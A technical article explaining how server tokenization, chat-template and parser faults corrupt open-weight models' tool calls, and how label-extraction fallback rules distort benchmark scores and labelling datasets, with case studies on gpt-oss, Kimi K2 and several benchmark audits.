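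The wrong channel can't be the whole reason the second call failed, because the search on the third turn was also on the analysis channel, and it ran. The published streams don't show what else was different about how the server handled the failed call.

### Why the damage stays in the conversation

Agents usually connect to a server through the Chat Completions interface, which OpenAI introduced and most other servers also implement. The server keeps no record of the tokens it generated. On every turn, the agent resends the whole conversation as JSON, and the server rebuilds the prompt from fields such as the tool's name and arguments. Each reply therefore goes from tokens to text to JSON and back to tokens.

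That round trip can change the tokens even when nothing has gone wrong. In an example from vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a model might generate the word "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", but the tokenizer might later split it into "HAV" and "ING". Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) explains that this happens because a tokenizer has one standard way to split a string, while a model can generate any sequence of tokens that spells it. The difference matters a great deal in reinforcement learning, where a trainer rewards a model for the exact tokens it generated but could adjust the probabilities of different ones. In a labelling pipeline, a different split of an ordinary word is probably harmless.

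The channel token is a control token, represented by a single reserved number. Once the server has decoded it into characters inside a tool's name, the tokenizer converts those characters into several ordinary tokens, as if someone had typed them. The prompt for the next turn then contains a strange tool name, and the model can't tell from the prompt that a control token was misplaced. Gupta and colleagues point out that the server can't repair the turn later either, because JSON doesn't distinguish a real control token from text that spells one.

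Well-formed turns also change slightly when the server rebuilds the conversation. For gpt-oss, the server deliberately leaves out old reasoning and writes earlier tool calls without the constrain token. vLLM's developers add that a tool-call parser sometimes corrects broken JSON, so the conversation no longer contains the model's mistake.

Templates can also change earlier tokens in a conversation. Hugging Face checked 19 model families and found that adding a tool's result left all the earlier tokens unchanged in 18 of them. The exception was Qwen3, whose template puts an empty reasoning block before the latest tool call and removes the block when the result arrives. Changing one line of the template fixed this.

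The general remedy is to keep the original token IDs and append new ones, without converting decoded text back into tokens. Developers call this "token-in, token-out", and the standard Chat Completions interface doesn't support it. A pipeline that sends each review as a separate request doesn't need it, because no reply goes back into a prompt. The problem returns if the pipeline sends a broken reply back to the model and asks for a correction.

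### From 42% to 64.64%

With the corrupted calls, gpt-oss-120b solved 42% of the SWE-Bench Verified tasks on the first attempt. OpenAI had published a score of 62%. After Gupta and colleagues fixed the handling of malformed replies, the model scored 64.64%.

Such a large gain from "rare token sequences" is plausible because small error rates add up over an agent's many turns, as they do over a long reply. If 1% of turns were corrupted, a 60-turn task would have a 45% chance of containing at least one corrupted turn, and each such turn can send the model off course, as in the SymPy example.

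The fix keeps the bad reply out of the conversation. When the server detects a malformed Harmony stream, it returns a 503 error (service temporarily unavailable). The agent program waits briefly and sends the same prompt again. The second attempt is usually well formed because the model samples its tokens at random. At temperature zero, a retry would often reproduce the same fault.

The source of the stray tokens is less clear. Gupta and colleagues first blame the sampling temperature of 1.0, which they consider high. That setting leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a misplaced control token with a small probability will occasionally appear. But in their notes on the SymPy stream, they write that the server inserted the extra channel token. They also report that the errors fell to zero on a corrected build of vLLM, and conclude that the fault was in the server, not the model's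 weights.

The drop to zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reported server change turns malformed replies into retries. This would hide the errors from the agent even if the model were still generating stray tokens. The model's raw output token IDs would show whether it was. Either way, the jump in score shows that the 42% greatly understated what the model could do.

A server normally saves its work on the beginning of a conversation and reuses it on the next turn, so the share of the prompt it can reuse should rise towards 100% as the conversation grows. Gupta and colleagues found the problem because this share sometimes fell to zero partway through the gpt-oss runs. The prompt the agent sent no longer matched the tokens the server had stored, and only the model's latest reply could differ. Many servers report this share, so an operator can monitor it without reading transcripts.

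### Mistakes in the published template

The chat template that came with the gpt-oss weights also had problems. A user reported on the download page for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that the template listed "commentary" as a valid channel even when a request included no tools. The user removed it for such requests and reran parts of BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark, in a mode where the model writes its calls as ordinary text. The score rose from 1.8% to 36.6% on simple Python tasks and from 13.0% to 56.5% on simple JavaScript tasks.

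One score fell, from 99.9% to 93.8%, on a test where the right response is to make no call, so a model that fails silently gets a nearly perfect score. These are one user's results, but the size of the change suggests that a single word in the prompt caused answers to go to a channel where the benchmark couldn't detect them.

Another user found several differences between the template for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the published description of Harmony. The template omitted the constrain token from past tool calls, and it treated any text before a tool call as private reasoning, although Harmony lets the model address the user there. The settings file also did not list the call token (number 200012) among the tokens that end a reply. The software therefore let the model keep writing after calling a tool, and the output became erratic.

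In the same discussion, an OpenAI employee confirmed that the company's guide wrongly ended past answers in a conversation with the return token instead of the end token. A developer who followed the guide would have built slightly incorrect prompts.

### Kimi K2: 218 tool calls where there should have been 1,286

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to make the model's tool calling on vLLM match that of Moonshot's own service. The test used 4,000 requests, some of which called for a tool. The table compares Moonshot's service with vLLM before and after the fixes.

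| | Moonshot's service | vLLM at first | vLLM after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls started | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid tool calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Valid share of calls started | 100% | 87.9% | 76.0% |

The main problem in the first run was that the model rarely started a tool call. Only 30 of the calls it did start were invalid. A developer who tracked only the share of valid calls would have seen a tolerable 88%, and then seen the repairs lower that share.

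The first fault was in the prompt. Kimi's template ends the prompt with control tokens that open the model's turn, but only if the server passes a setting called "add_generation_prompt". For security reasons, vLLM passed only the settings that a template's code declared by name. Kimi's code accepted this one through a catch-all parameter, so vLLM dropped it without a warning. The prompt then stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation in plain text.

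The engineer found this fault by running the template separately and sending the finished string to a lower-level interface that doesn't apply a template. Most of the failures disappeared. Moonshot then declared the setting by name in the files that come with the model.

The second fault appeared in conversations that already contained a tool call. The text part of such a message is often empty. vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item, and Kimi's template, which expected plain text, printed the list itself into the prompt:

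~~~
[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]
~~~

This code fragment then sat between the control token that opened the model's message and the one that opened its tool call. Moonshot changed the template to accept both text and lists.

The third fault was in the parser. Kimi K2 gives each tool call an identifier such as "functions.search:2", made up of a fixed prefix, the tool's name and a counter. The parser found the name by splitting the identifier at the full stop and then at the colon. Sometimes the model wrote "search:2" instead. The parser then crashed because there was no full stop to split at, and the server threw away the otherwise valid call.

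The model had often copied the short form from earlier messages in the test conversations. Moonshot's service renames all such identifiers before passing them to the model, but vLLM did not. Repairing the prompts made the short form less frequent. Moonshot advises anyone running the model to rename the identifiers too.

After the repairs, 1,007 of 1,325 calls were valid. The post's text gives 971 valid calls and 316 invalid ones, but Moonshot's published results also give 1,007 of 1,325. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents these with the "Enforcer", a form of constrained decoding covered in a later section. The perfect score in the first column was therefore achieved by the model plus two helper programs that don't come with the weights.

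### Comparing hosts of the same weights

Many companies sell access to open-weight models, so users of "the same model" may be using quite different systems. Moonshot AI created a public test, *K2 Vendor Verifier*, to compare these hosts. It sends the same 4,000 requests to each host and calculates two scores.

The first score measures whether a host calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's service. Precision is the share of the host's calls that the official service also made, recall is the share of the official service's calls that the host also made, and the score combines them:

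F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The repaired vLLM had a precision of 81.96% and a recall of 85.24%, for an F1 score of 83.57%. That works out to about 1,086 requests on which both systems called a tool, about 239 on which only vLLM did, and about 188 on which only the official service did.

The repaired server scored 83.57%, while Moonshot's own service averaged 84% when tested repeatedly against itself. On this measure, the two were indistinguishable. The model samples its replies, so even a perfect copy wouldn't agree with the original every time. Moonshot accepts anything above 80% for this version of the model.

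The second score is the valid share from the earlier table, which Moonshot calls schema accuracy. It counts the replies whose tool call fits the declared schema and divides by all replies that called a tool. These are some of the results from November 2025:

| Host or server | Agreement on when to call | Tool calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | (reference) | 1,274 | 100% |
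| Fireworks | at least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| vLLM | at least 80% | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| SGLang | at least 80% | 1,269 | 73.1% |
| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

The two scores detect different faults. Groq's calls were all valid, but its choices about when to call a tool differed too often from the official service's. Together called tools at the right times, but more than a quarter of its calls broke the schema. Six of the listed hosts and servers had a schema accuracy between 72% and 76%, which suggests that they lacked the same component. The Enforcer is an obvious candidate, though the test can't confirm it.

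Neither score measures whether a call was sensible. A host that searched for the wrong thing would lose no points if its JSON was valid. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of the test that others can run on 2,000 of the requests, keeps the official tool calls in its data so that later measures can compare the contents.

Moonshot has since replaced this test with a broader one, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users kept reporting oddly low benchmark scores, many of which came from wrong sampling settings. The new test therefore first checks that a host enforces the right settings. It then runs two sets of image questions, a set of competition mathematics problems, the tool-call test described above and a set of programming tasks. The mathematics problems are included because they need very long replies, which expose errors in how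 a server stores its intermediate work, or damage from quantization (storing a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory). The whole test takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers.

Hosts can differ even when no tools are involved. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, discussed mathematics scores for gpt-oss-120b measured by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Several hosts scored 93.3%, while Microsoft Azure scored 80.0%. A Microsoft engineer traced the gap to an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at "medium". As with Kimi's missing setting, the server discarded the option without warning. After an update, Azure matched the top hosts.

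### Reasoning tags and text that arrives in pieces

Many open-weight models write their reasoning between an opening and a closing tag, and the server separates it from the answer. Most servers can also stream a reply, sending it piece by piece as the model generates it. A streaming parser has to classify each piece before the rest arrives.

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a fault the company found when it ran its coding models with vLLM's existing parsers. One parser checked whether the model had finished reasoning by searching the whole prompt for a closing tag. Poolside's models keep their earlier reasoning in the conversation, so from the second turn onwards the prompt always contained a closing tag. The parser could therefore treat new reasoning as finished before it had begun and return it as part of the answer. Poolside's replacement checks only the current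 turn.

The other fault deleted text. The parsers worked only if each streamed piece contained one token. A piece can contain several, for example when the server generates tokens faster than it sends them, or when it uses speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. If a piece contained a boundary token followed by the start of the answer, the parser silently dropped the rest of the piece. In the blender review, if the closing reasoning tag and the first brace arrived in the same piece, the stream parser could drop the brace, and the JSON parser would then reject a record the model had written correctly.

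Poolside notes that the result looked the same as a model misusing its control tokens. The fault also depended on timing, so it could appear and disappear as server load changed, even with the same model, prompt and temperature.

Training can also cause real misuse. Poolside introduced new control tokens for its models and at first left their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model) at random values until late in training. This made training unstable in the larger model. Poolside got the fewest badly formatted tool calls when it started each new embedding at the average of the embeddings of the ordinary tokens that spell the control token's name, then ran a 100-step warm-up.

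### How often is the server to blame?

NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) offers a rough answer for one server. In June 2026 the company ran a few dozen test requests on each of seven open-weight models using its Dynamo software, and sorted the failures by probable cause. It tested both the released version of Dynamo and a later development version. The server columns include requests that timed out. The remaining failures come from the model or have no clear cause.

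| Model | Release: failures | Release: server or parser | Later version: failures | Later version: server or parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 22 of 36 | 21 | 2 of 36 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 14 of 48 | 2 | 14 of 48 | 2 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 8 of 46 | 2 | 4 of 46 | 2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 4 of 48 | 4 | 3 of 48 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 48 | 2 | 2 of 46 | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 of 48 | 1 | 0 of 46 | 0 |
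| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 46 | 0 | 0 of 46 | 0 |

The share of failures caused by the server rather than the model varies widely between models. With Kimi K2.6, the release often left tool calls inside the reasoning text, and a server update removed all 21 of the model's failures. With GPT-OSS 120B, no parser could have fixed most of the failures, such as making one tool call when the prompt asked for several. The counts are small, and NVIDIA was judging its own software, but the results count against any simple rule that the model is usually at fault or that the server usually is.

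For four of the seven models in the later version, text resembling a control token came back altered, missing or cut off when a test required it in a tool call argument. Gemma 4's response contained a properly structured call, but a database query inside it ended just before the marker-like text. A validator would accept such a record because the error is in a value. NVIDIA attributes the error to the parser. Pipelines that process source code, web pages or logs from other models are the most likely to encounter such text.

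### Where to look first

When replies fail for no obvious reason, four checks in this order can locate the fault.

1. **Token IDs.** Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the exact IDs of both the prompt and the reply if the request sets "return_token_ids" to true. These come first because every other view is a decoded version of them. They show whether a control token is the real reserved number or ordinary text that spells it, and whether the model generated it or the server added it later. It's best to save them for every failed request, since a sampled reply may never occur again.

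2. **The rendered prompt.** Decoding the prompt's IDs shows what the model actually read. The things to look for are a missing opening for the model's turn, program code where text should be, and tools or channels that don't belong to the request. Even a missing newline or an extra space can noticeably hurt a model, according to Poolside, which checks during training that its production template reproduces the stored conversation exactly. If sending the finished prompt directly to the model cures the problem, as it mostly did for Kimi K2, the fault is in how the server applies the template.

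3. **The raw text.** This is the reply decoded with its control tokens left in. If it contains a complete and correct record, the model did its job and a later stage lost the record. If the raw text itself has a code fence, a chatty introduction or a missing brace, the cause is the model, the prompt or the length limit.

4. **The parser.** A developer can feed the saved text to the parser all at once, then one token at a time, then in pieces of several tokens. The results should be identical. If they differ, the parser has a streaming fault like the one Poolside found.

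Customers of a hosted service often can't get the token IDs or the raw text, but they can still send a few hundred identical requests to a second host that runs the same weights with the same sampling settings. If one host fails far more often than the other, rewording the prompt is probably not the first fix to try.

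## How does a malformed answer become a wrong label?

The server faults in the last section mostly caused visible failures, such as a rejected tool call. A labelling pipeline can also go wrong without raising an error. The model returns text in the wrong format, the pipeline's code picks a label from it anyway, and the label passes every later check because it is on the permitted list.

A label extractor, the code that converts a model's answer into a label, combines a parser with a fallback rule. Either part can produce a label that the model did not give.

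Most of the detailed evidence comes from grading studies, in which a program extracts a model's answer to a test question and compares it with a reference answer. A labelling pipeline extracts answers in the same way but has no reference answer, so only some of the results apply to it directly.

### Six patterns, tried in order

Parsers for free text often work as a cascade, which tries a reliable pattern first and moves on to looser ones if it fails. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, describe one in detail. They used 16 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters as judges. Each judge read a question, a reference answer and another model's solution, and had to rule the solution correct or incorrect. The parser looks for the verdict in these places:

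1. inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that many models use for final answers
2. in bold type
3. after a phrase such as "verdict:" or "the answer is"
4. at the very start of the reply
5. in a sentence such as "therefore, ..." or "the solution is ..."
6. anywhere, taking the last occurrence of "correct" or "incorrect"

The verdict comes from the first level with a match. If that level has several matches, the last one counts, because a model's last statement is usually its final answer. If no level matches, the verdict is "undefined" and the judge gets no credit.

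A judge might put "correct" in bold next to an intermediate step and end with "therefore, the solution is incorrect". This parser would record "correct", because it ranks bold type above an ordinary sentence. The sixth level ignores the "correct" inside "incorrect", but it can still match the "correct" in "not correct".

Laddha and colleagues call the share of replies in which the parser found a verdict the "instruction following rate". It was above 99% for 13 of the 16 judges and lowest, at 94.0%, for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. But a reply counts even if only the parser's sixth level matched, so the rate can be higher than the share of replies that followed the format. Recording which level matched would separate the two.

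Simpler cascades are also in use. *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark about cultural norms, looks for a field that begins with "Label:" and searches the whole reply for a keyword if the field is missing. For questions with six options, it takes the first standalone letter from A to F. A reply that began "A guest should remove their shoes" could therefore count as a vote for option A.

### First match, last match and partial match

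Suppose the shop's developer adds a keyword search to handle replies that aren't valid JSON. The simplest version records "complaint" if the word appears anywhere in the reply. It mislabels every "not a complaint" reply, because that label contains the word "complaint".

Matching only whole words doesn't help, since "complaint" is a whole word in "not a complaint". A better version searches for complete labels and tries the longer one first at each position, but it also needs a rule for replies that contain both labels. The table shows what three versions would record.

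| Reply | A person's reading | Any "complaint" | First complete label | Last complete label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a complaint. | not a complaint | complaint | not a complaint | not a complaint |
| A complaint? No, this is not a complaint. | not a complaint | complaint | complaint | not a complaint |
| Complaint. I considered "not a complaint", but the jug was cracked. | complaint | complaint | complaint | not a complaint |
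| This isn't a complaint. | not a complaint | complaint | complaint | complaint |
| The jug was cracked. | no answer | no match | no match | no match |

Taking the last match suits models that reason before they answer, and taking the first suits models that answer and then explain. Neither method can handle an answer that negates a label with "isn't". Changing the labels to "complaint" and "other" would prevent one label from appearing inside the other, and it takes no extra work if the developer does it before the run.

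Searching a broken JSON reply for a keyword is riskier still, because the "reason" field is ordinary prose. If a truncated reply contains the reason "The customer makes no complaint about delivery", the search will find the keyword in that sentence.

### A verdict count that could not be right

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) document a similar mistake of their own in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*. They measured how often two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, abandon correct answers when a user objects. A closed model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged each answer as CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR.

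The first judged run, on Qwen's answers, gave 190 CORRECT, 0 INCORRECT, 10 RETRACTED and 0 UNCLEAR. By this count, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had answered every trivia question correctly before the user objected. The researchers had already read transcripts containing wrong answers, so they knew the zero was impossible. Their parser first checked whether the verdict contained the string "CORRECT", which is also part of "INCORRECT", so it labeled wrong answers as correct. They fixed it by matching whole words and testing for INCORRECT first. They had saved the transcripts, so they only had to repeat the grading.

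The judge had followed its format, so the fallback rule never ran. The parser reversed the meaning of valid verdicts, and the bug was easy to notice because it emptied a whole category. In the shop's pipeline, the keyword search would run only on replies that weren't valid JSON, so the count of "not a complaint" would be slightly too low but still plausible.

Aamir and Bin Adil also tested a program that marks an answer correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. The reply "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains "Mars", so the program marks it correct even though the model has switched to a wrong answer. This method underestimated how often the models gave in by about 18 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Llama.

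### What eight benchmarks do when the parser finds nothing

The most thorough study of fallback rules is Hasan and Lwowski's *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026). They examined the scoring code of eight peer-reviewed benchmarks for models that read images. They ran five open-weight models that fit on a single 16 GB graphics card, used greedy decoding, and stored one reply per question. They then scored the same replies under different rules, so any difference in score must come from the rule.

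The MMAD benchmark contains questions about industrial parts. A typical question is whether a part is defective, with the options "Yes" and "No". One model replied, "The object is a nail." When MMAD's code can't read a reply, it compares the reply's characters with each option and picks the closest. The code sets the minimum similarity to zero, so any text matches an option. This reply matched "Yes", which happened to be the reference answer, so the model got the point.

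The eight benchmarks deal with unreadable replies in five ways. The last two columns give the range across the five models.

| Benchmark | Fallback rule | Replies affected (%) | Points gained over marking them wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAD | closest option | 0–37 | 0–22.0 |
| OmniMedVQA | closest option | 1–39 | 0.5–8.3 |
| PMC-VQA | closest option | 0–61 | 0–9.7 |
| MMMU | random option | 4–27 | 0.7–8.7 |
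| ScienceQA | random option | 7–84 | 2.7–30.3 |
| POPE | always "yes" | 0–5 | 0–2.5 |
| MathVista | a model extracts the answer, then closest option | 1–4 | 0.4–1.7 |
| MathVision | abstain (mark wrong) | 54–69 | 0 |

On MMAD's 1,670 questions, Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% with the closest-option rule and 44.4% with abstention. Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% and 52.2% under the same two rules. The other three models, Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, always gave a readable letter, so their scores were identical under both rules. A developer who tested the scoring code on only one of those three would not see the problem.

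MMAD's prompt tells the model to answer directly with the option's letter, so the unreadable replies weren't the result of a vague prompt. Pixtral failed to do so on 489 questions, and once replied, "Here's the option's letter from the choices directly." Raising the length limit from 16 to 64 tokens reduced the share of unreadable replies only from 29% to 27% for Pixtral and from 37% to 33% for Llama, so the limit wasn't the main cause either.

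Changing the fallback rule alone didn't reliably change which model came first on any benchmark. The harm is to the scores themselves, which matter to anyone deciding whether a model is good enough to use.

### Where the 22 points come from

A short calculation explains the size of the gain. Both rules give the same result for every reply the parser can read. For the rest, abstention gives no points, while the fallback gives a point whenever its pick happens to match the reference answer. Therefore:

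Gain over abstention = non-compliance rate × chance that the fallback hits the reference answer

The non-compliance rate is the share of replies that trigger the fallback rule. For Pixtral, the rate was 489/1,670, or 0.293, and the gain was 0.212. Dividing the gain by the rate gives 0.72, so the fallback matched the reference answer on about 72% of the unreadable replies. For Llama, the same calculation (0.220/0.37) gives about 60%.

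A coin toss would be right half the time and give Pixtral about 14.6 points, while a random choice among four options would give it 7.3. The closest-option rule did better than a coin toss because it tended to select "Yes", which was the more common correct answer. This is why the largest distortion appears on a simple two-option benchmark. It also means the 72% does not measure the model's ability to spot defects.

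The formula holds only if the rules agree on every readable reply. PMC-VQA's code doesn't meet this condition because it compares every reply with the options, even when the parser has already found a letter. On 153 of 600 questions, it replaced a correct answer from Llama with a different option. These replacements lowered Llama's score by 21 points overall, while the fallback itself raised it by two.

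### What the models had actually answered

To find out which rule was more accurate, Hasan and Lwowski had people read 130 of the MMAD replies: 110 that the parser could not read and 20 that it could, as a check. The readers saw the question, the options and the reply, but not the reference answer or any rule's result. They recorded which option the model had chosen, or noted that it had chosen none or contradicted itself.

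Two people labeled the same 40 replies and agreed on 38. A closed model, Claude Opus 4.8, then labeled all 130 replies and matched the human label on 127. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.91 between the two people and 0.956 between the model and the human labels.

The models chose an option in only 23% of the 110 unreadable replies and gave the correct answer in words in 17%. The closest-option rule gave credit for 72% of these replies, and abstention gave credit for none. The 72% covers Pixtral and Llama together and matches Pixtral's figure above by coincidence. Abstention therefore understated accuracy on these replies by 17 points, while the closest-option rule overstated it by about 55.

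That ranking didn't hold in a smaller check on PMC-VQA, which asks medical questions with about four options. The official scorer marked 15 of 48 Llama replies wrong although they gave the correct answer, and it gave undeserved credit to only four. The same kind of rule can therefore raise one model's score and lower another's, depending on how the models phrase their replies and how similar the options look.

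### When the parser is the problem

The audit's largest single effect came from a parser. ScienceQA's code accepts an answer only in the form "The answer is B.", but the models usually wrote "The answer is (B)." The parser failed on 507 of Llama's replies, of which 460 contained the bracketed form and none was truncated. The scoring code replaced these answers with random options. When Hasan and Lwowski accepted both spellings and marked the remaining failures wrong, Llama's score rose 29.5 points, from 44.8% to 74.3%, and Llama moved from last to fourth among the five models.

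A parser can record the wrong answer without any parse failure if a reply contains several matching letters and it keeps the wrong one. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model, had a non-compliance rate of zero on MMAD, but its reasoning repeats the list of options before it answers, so the reply contains several letters that a parser could pick up. Of the 13 versions of MMAD's test program, 11 keep the last matching letter and two keep the first. The last-match versions gave the model 78.4%, and the first-match versions scored the same replies 9.5 points lower, at 68.9%. The last match was the model's stated answer in all 1,666 replies where this could be checked.

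Text-only reasoning models have the same problem. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five open-weight reasoning models with several extraction rules. The table shows percentage scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Extraction rule | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation toolkit's strict pattern | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
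| Evaluation toolkit's loose pattern | 33.3 | 33.5 | 19.3 | 69.2 | 85.1 |
| Format requested in the prompt | 93.5 | 92.2 | 88.6 | 54.8 | 85.8 |
| Many variants of "the answer is" | 89.6 | 87.6 | 91.9 | 63.1 | 83.4 |
| Second call to the model | 95.0 | 93.8 | 91.1 | 76.0 | 91.1 |

No single pattern is best for every model. The loose pattern works well for R1-Qwen3-8B but misses most of Qwen3-32B's answers. The rule in the third row also changes the prompt, so that row doesn't compare parsers alone. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, the smallest of the three Qwen3 models ranked first under the strict pattern and last under the broader set of phrases.

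Jo and colleagues also found mistakes that adding more patterns wouldn't fix. A rule that took the last single capital letter read the "C" in a unit of measurement as option C. Questions that ask which option is *not* correct also cause errors. While reasoning, the model may write that "B is correct", meaning that B is a true statement and therefore the wrong choice, but the parser records B as the answer.

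These problems predate reasoning models. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied the extraction rules of three popular evaluation toolkits to one open-weight model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its GSM8K score was 80.3%, 77.0% or 2.2%, depending on the toolkit.

### The case for each rule

**Closest option.** Choosing the permitted label most similar in spelling to the model's reply can recover near misses. If the model writes "complaints" or "not complaint", the closest label is probably the intended one. But this rule also assigns a label when nothing in the reply resembles one. Requiring a minimum similarity would prevent many of these matches, but the rule can still pick the wrong label when two labels look alike, as "complaint" and "not a complaint" do.

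Some pipelines pick a random option when they fail to extract an answer. Random choice doesn't favour any label, and its expected hit rate is easy to calculate, but the answers are still made up and the result changes with the random seed. The rule is common because toolkits include it. VLMEvalKit, the software behind a public leaderboard of image-reading models, is one that does.

Assigning a default class to every unreadable reply is simple and repeatable. On POPE, where at most 5% of replies were unreadable, labeling those replies "yes" added no more than 2.5 points. But the invented labels all fall into one category, which inflates its count, and they can't be told apart from real labels unless the pipeline marks them.

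**Abstention** is the only one of the four fallbacks that never assigns an answer the model didn't give. On MathVision, more than half of every model's replies were unreadable, and the fallback added nothing to any score. But abstention loses answers the model gave in words, and in grading it also hides the reason for a low score. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) compared models at classifying social media posts about mental health and scored unreadable labels as wrong. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Luna returned no valid label on 15.1% of the full posts. Its F1 averaged across the categories was 0.667, the lowest in the study, although it scored a competitive 0.806 on the anxiety category. Readers can't tell from the average alone whether the model misunderstood posts or failed to name a category.

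The choice of label for unreadable replies makes no difference if every reply can be read. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) used a model to judge 72,620 outputs. Its parser searched for an allowed label if it couldn't read the judge's JSON, and was set to record "unknown" if that failed too, but it never recorded one.

In likelihood scoring, a program skips the text and chooses the option the model gives the highest probability. This always produces a permitted label, and anyone running an open-weight model can get the probabilities. But a model may favour a particular letter whatever the question is. On OmniMedVQA, Llama gave the highest probability to "A" on 459 of 600 questions, although "A" was correct only 29% of the time. Its accuracy was 40.3% with likelihood scoring and 56.5% with the closest-option rule. In *Mind the Gap*,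 Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense found that accuracy could also differ by up to 11% depending on how the software tokenized the space after "Answer:".

Another option is to make a second call to a model to interpret the unclear reply. On MathVista, adding this step before the closest-option rule cut the unearned gain from about 10 points to 0.9. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in many languages, uses it for yes-or-no answers. If a reply doesn't begin with "yes" or "no", Claude Haiku 4.5 classifies it as one or the other from its text alone. Fewer than 2% of replies needed this step, and a manual check of about 50 cases per language found no errors.

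The task given to the second model should be narrow. In M-GATE, that model is not given the original question, so it has little chance to answer it. Jo and colleagues instead send the question and the reasoning back to a model with the word "Answer:" at the end. On MMLU, this scored 1.2 to 5.0 points higher than the best pattern for each model. When the two methods gave different answers, this one agreed with human readers far more often, so the gain is not just from lucky guesses. However, the new answer can differ from one the model had already stated. If the reasoning was cut off before a conclusion, the second call completes the task instead of extracting an answer from the first reply.

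Even models trained only to extract answers can mislabel a malformed reply. When a reply contradicts itself, they tend to pick an option where a person would record that there is no valid answer, and they sometimes solve the question themselves. General models can be worse. When Jo and colleagues asked models to decide whether answers to trivia questions matched the reference, Qwen3-32B marked 3.1% of its own answers correct, while R1-Llama-8B marked 93.9% of the same answers correct.

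### From grading to labelling

Parser errors matter more in labelling than in grading, because a labelling pipeline needs the label itself. In grading, a failed extraction counts as a wrong answer, so the grade is still right if the model's answer was wrong. Yu and colleagues measured both label and grade accuracy on tasks where the answer was a category, such as the sentiment of a text. The patterns in LM Eval Harness, a widely used toolkit, extracted the right label from 83.8% of replies but led to the right grade for 97.5%. On the same tasks, the smallest xFinder model, with 0.5 billion parameters, extracted 92.8% of labels correctly, compared with 67.1% for GPT-4.

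The formula for the fallback's gain also applies here, with the true label in place of the reference answer. The share of wrong labels that the fallback adds to the data is the non-compliance rate multiplied by the chance that the fallback picks the wrong label. In the earlier example, the model gave broken replies to 2,000 of 100,000 reviews. If the fallback picked the true label 72% of the time, as it did for Pixtral, the shop would store 560 wrong labels. The other 1,440 would be right only by luck. If the fallback always recorded "complaint" and the share of complaints fell from 72% to 30%, the same 2,000 broken replies would produce 1,400 wrong labels.

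Non-compliance rates in most text labelling are probably lower than the audit found. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports how often 18 models, 16 of them open-weight, gave answers that didn't fit any category in text annotation tasks. For most combinations of model and task, the rate was zero or well below 1%. The exceptions were large and hard to predict. Gemma-3-1b gave unusable answers for 34.4% of the items in a fake-news task, while the slightly larger Llama-3.2-1B did so for only 0.5%. On two politeness tasks, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 failed on 7.0% and 7.6% of items, more often than the four-billion-parameter version. A fallback rule may therefore affect almost none of one model's labels and determine a third of another's.

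A grader can mark an unreadable answer wrong, but a labelling pipeline without reference answers has nothing to grade against, so it abstains by leaving the row empty or dropping the review. Abstaining avoids inventing a label, but it can bias the dataset if some kinds of review produce more unreadable replies than others.

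## How do parse failures distort a whole dataset?

A pipeline that leaves unreadable replies blank calculates its totals only from the replies that parsed. For example, a model might label each review as a complaint or not. If its replies fail to parse equally often for complaints and other reviews, the complaint rate among the parsed replies is still right, apart from random variation. If they fail more often for complaints, the rate comes out too low, and no one can detect the error from the stored labels alone.

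### Ninety failures in a thousand reviews

Suppose the shop has 1,000 reviews, of which 200 are complaints. The model's reply fails to parse for 25% of the complaints and 5% of the other reviews, and every label that does parse is correct. The pipeline then has 150 labeled complaints, 760 other labeled reviews and 90 unreadable replies.

The true complaint rate is 20%. Discarding the 90 outputs that failed to parse gives a rate of 150/910, or 16.5%. Recording them all as "not a complaint" gives 150/1,000, or 15%, and recording them all as complaints gives 240/1,000, or 24%.

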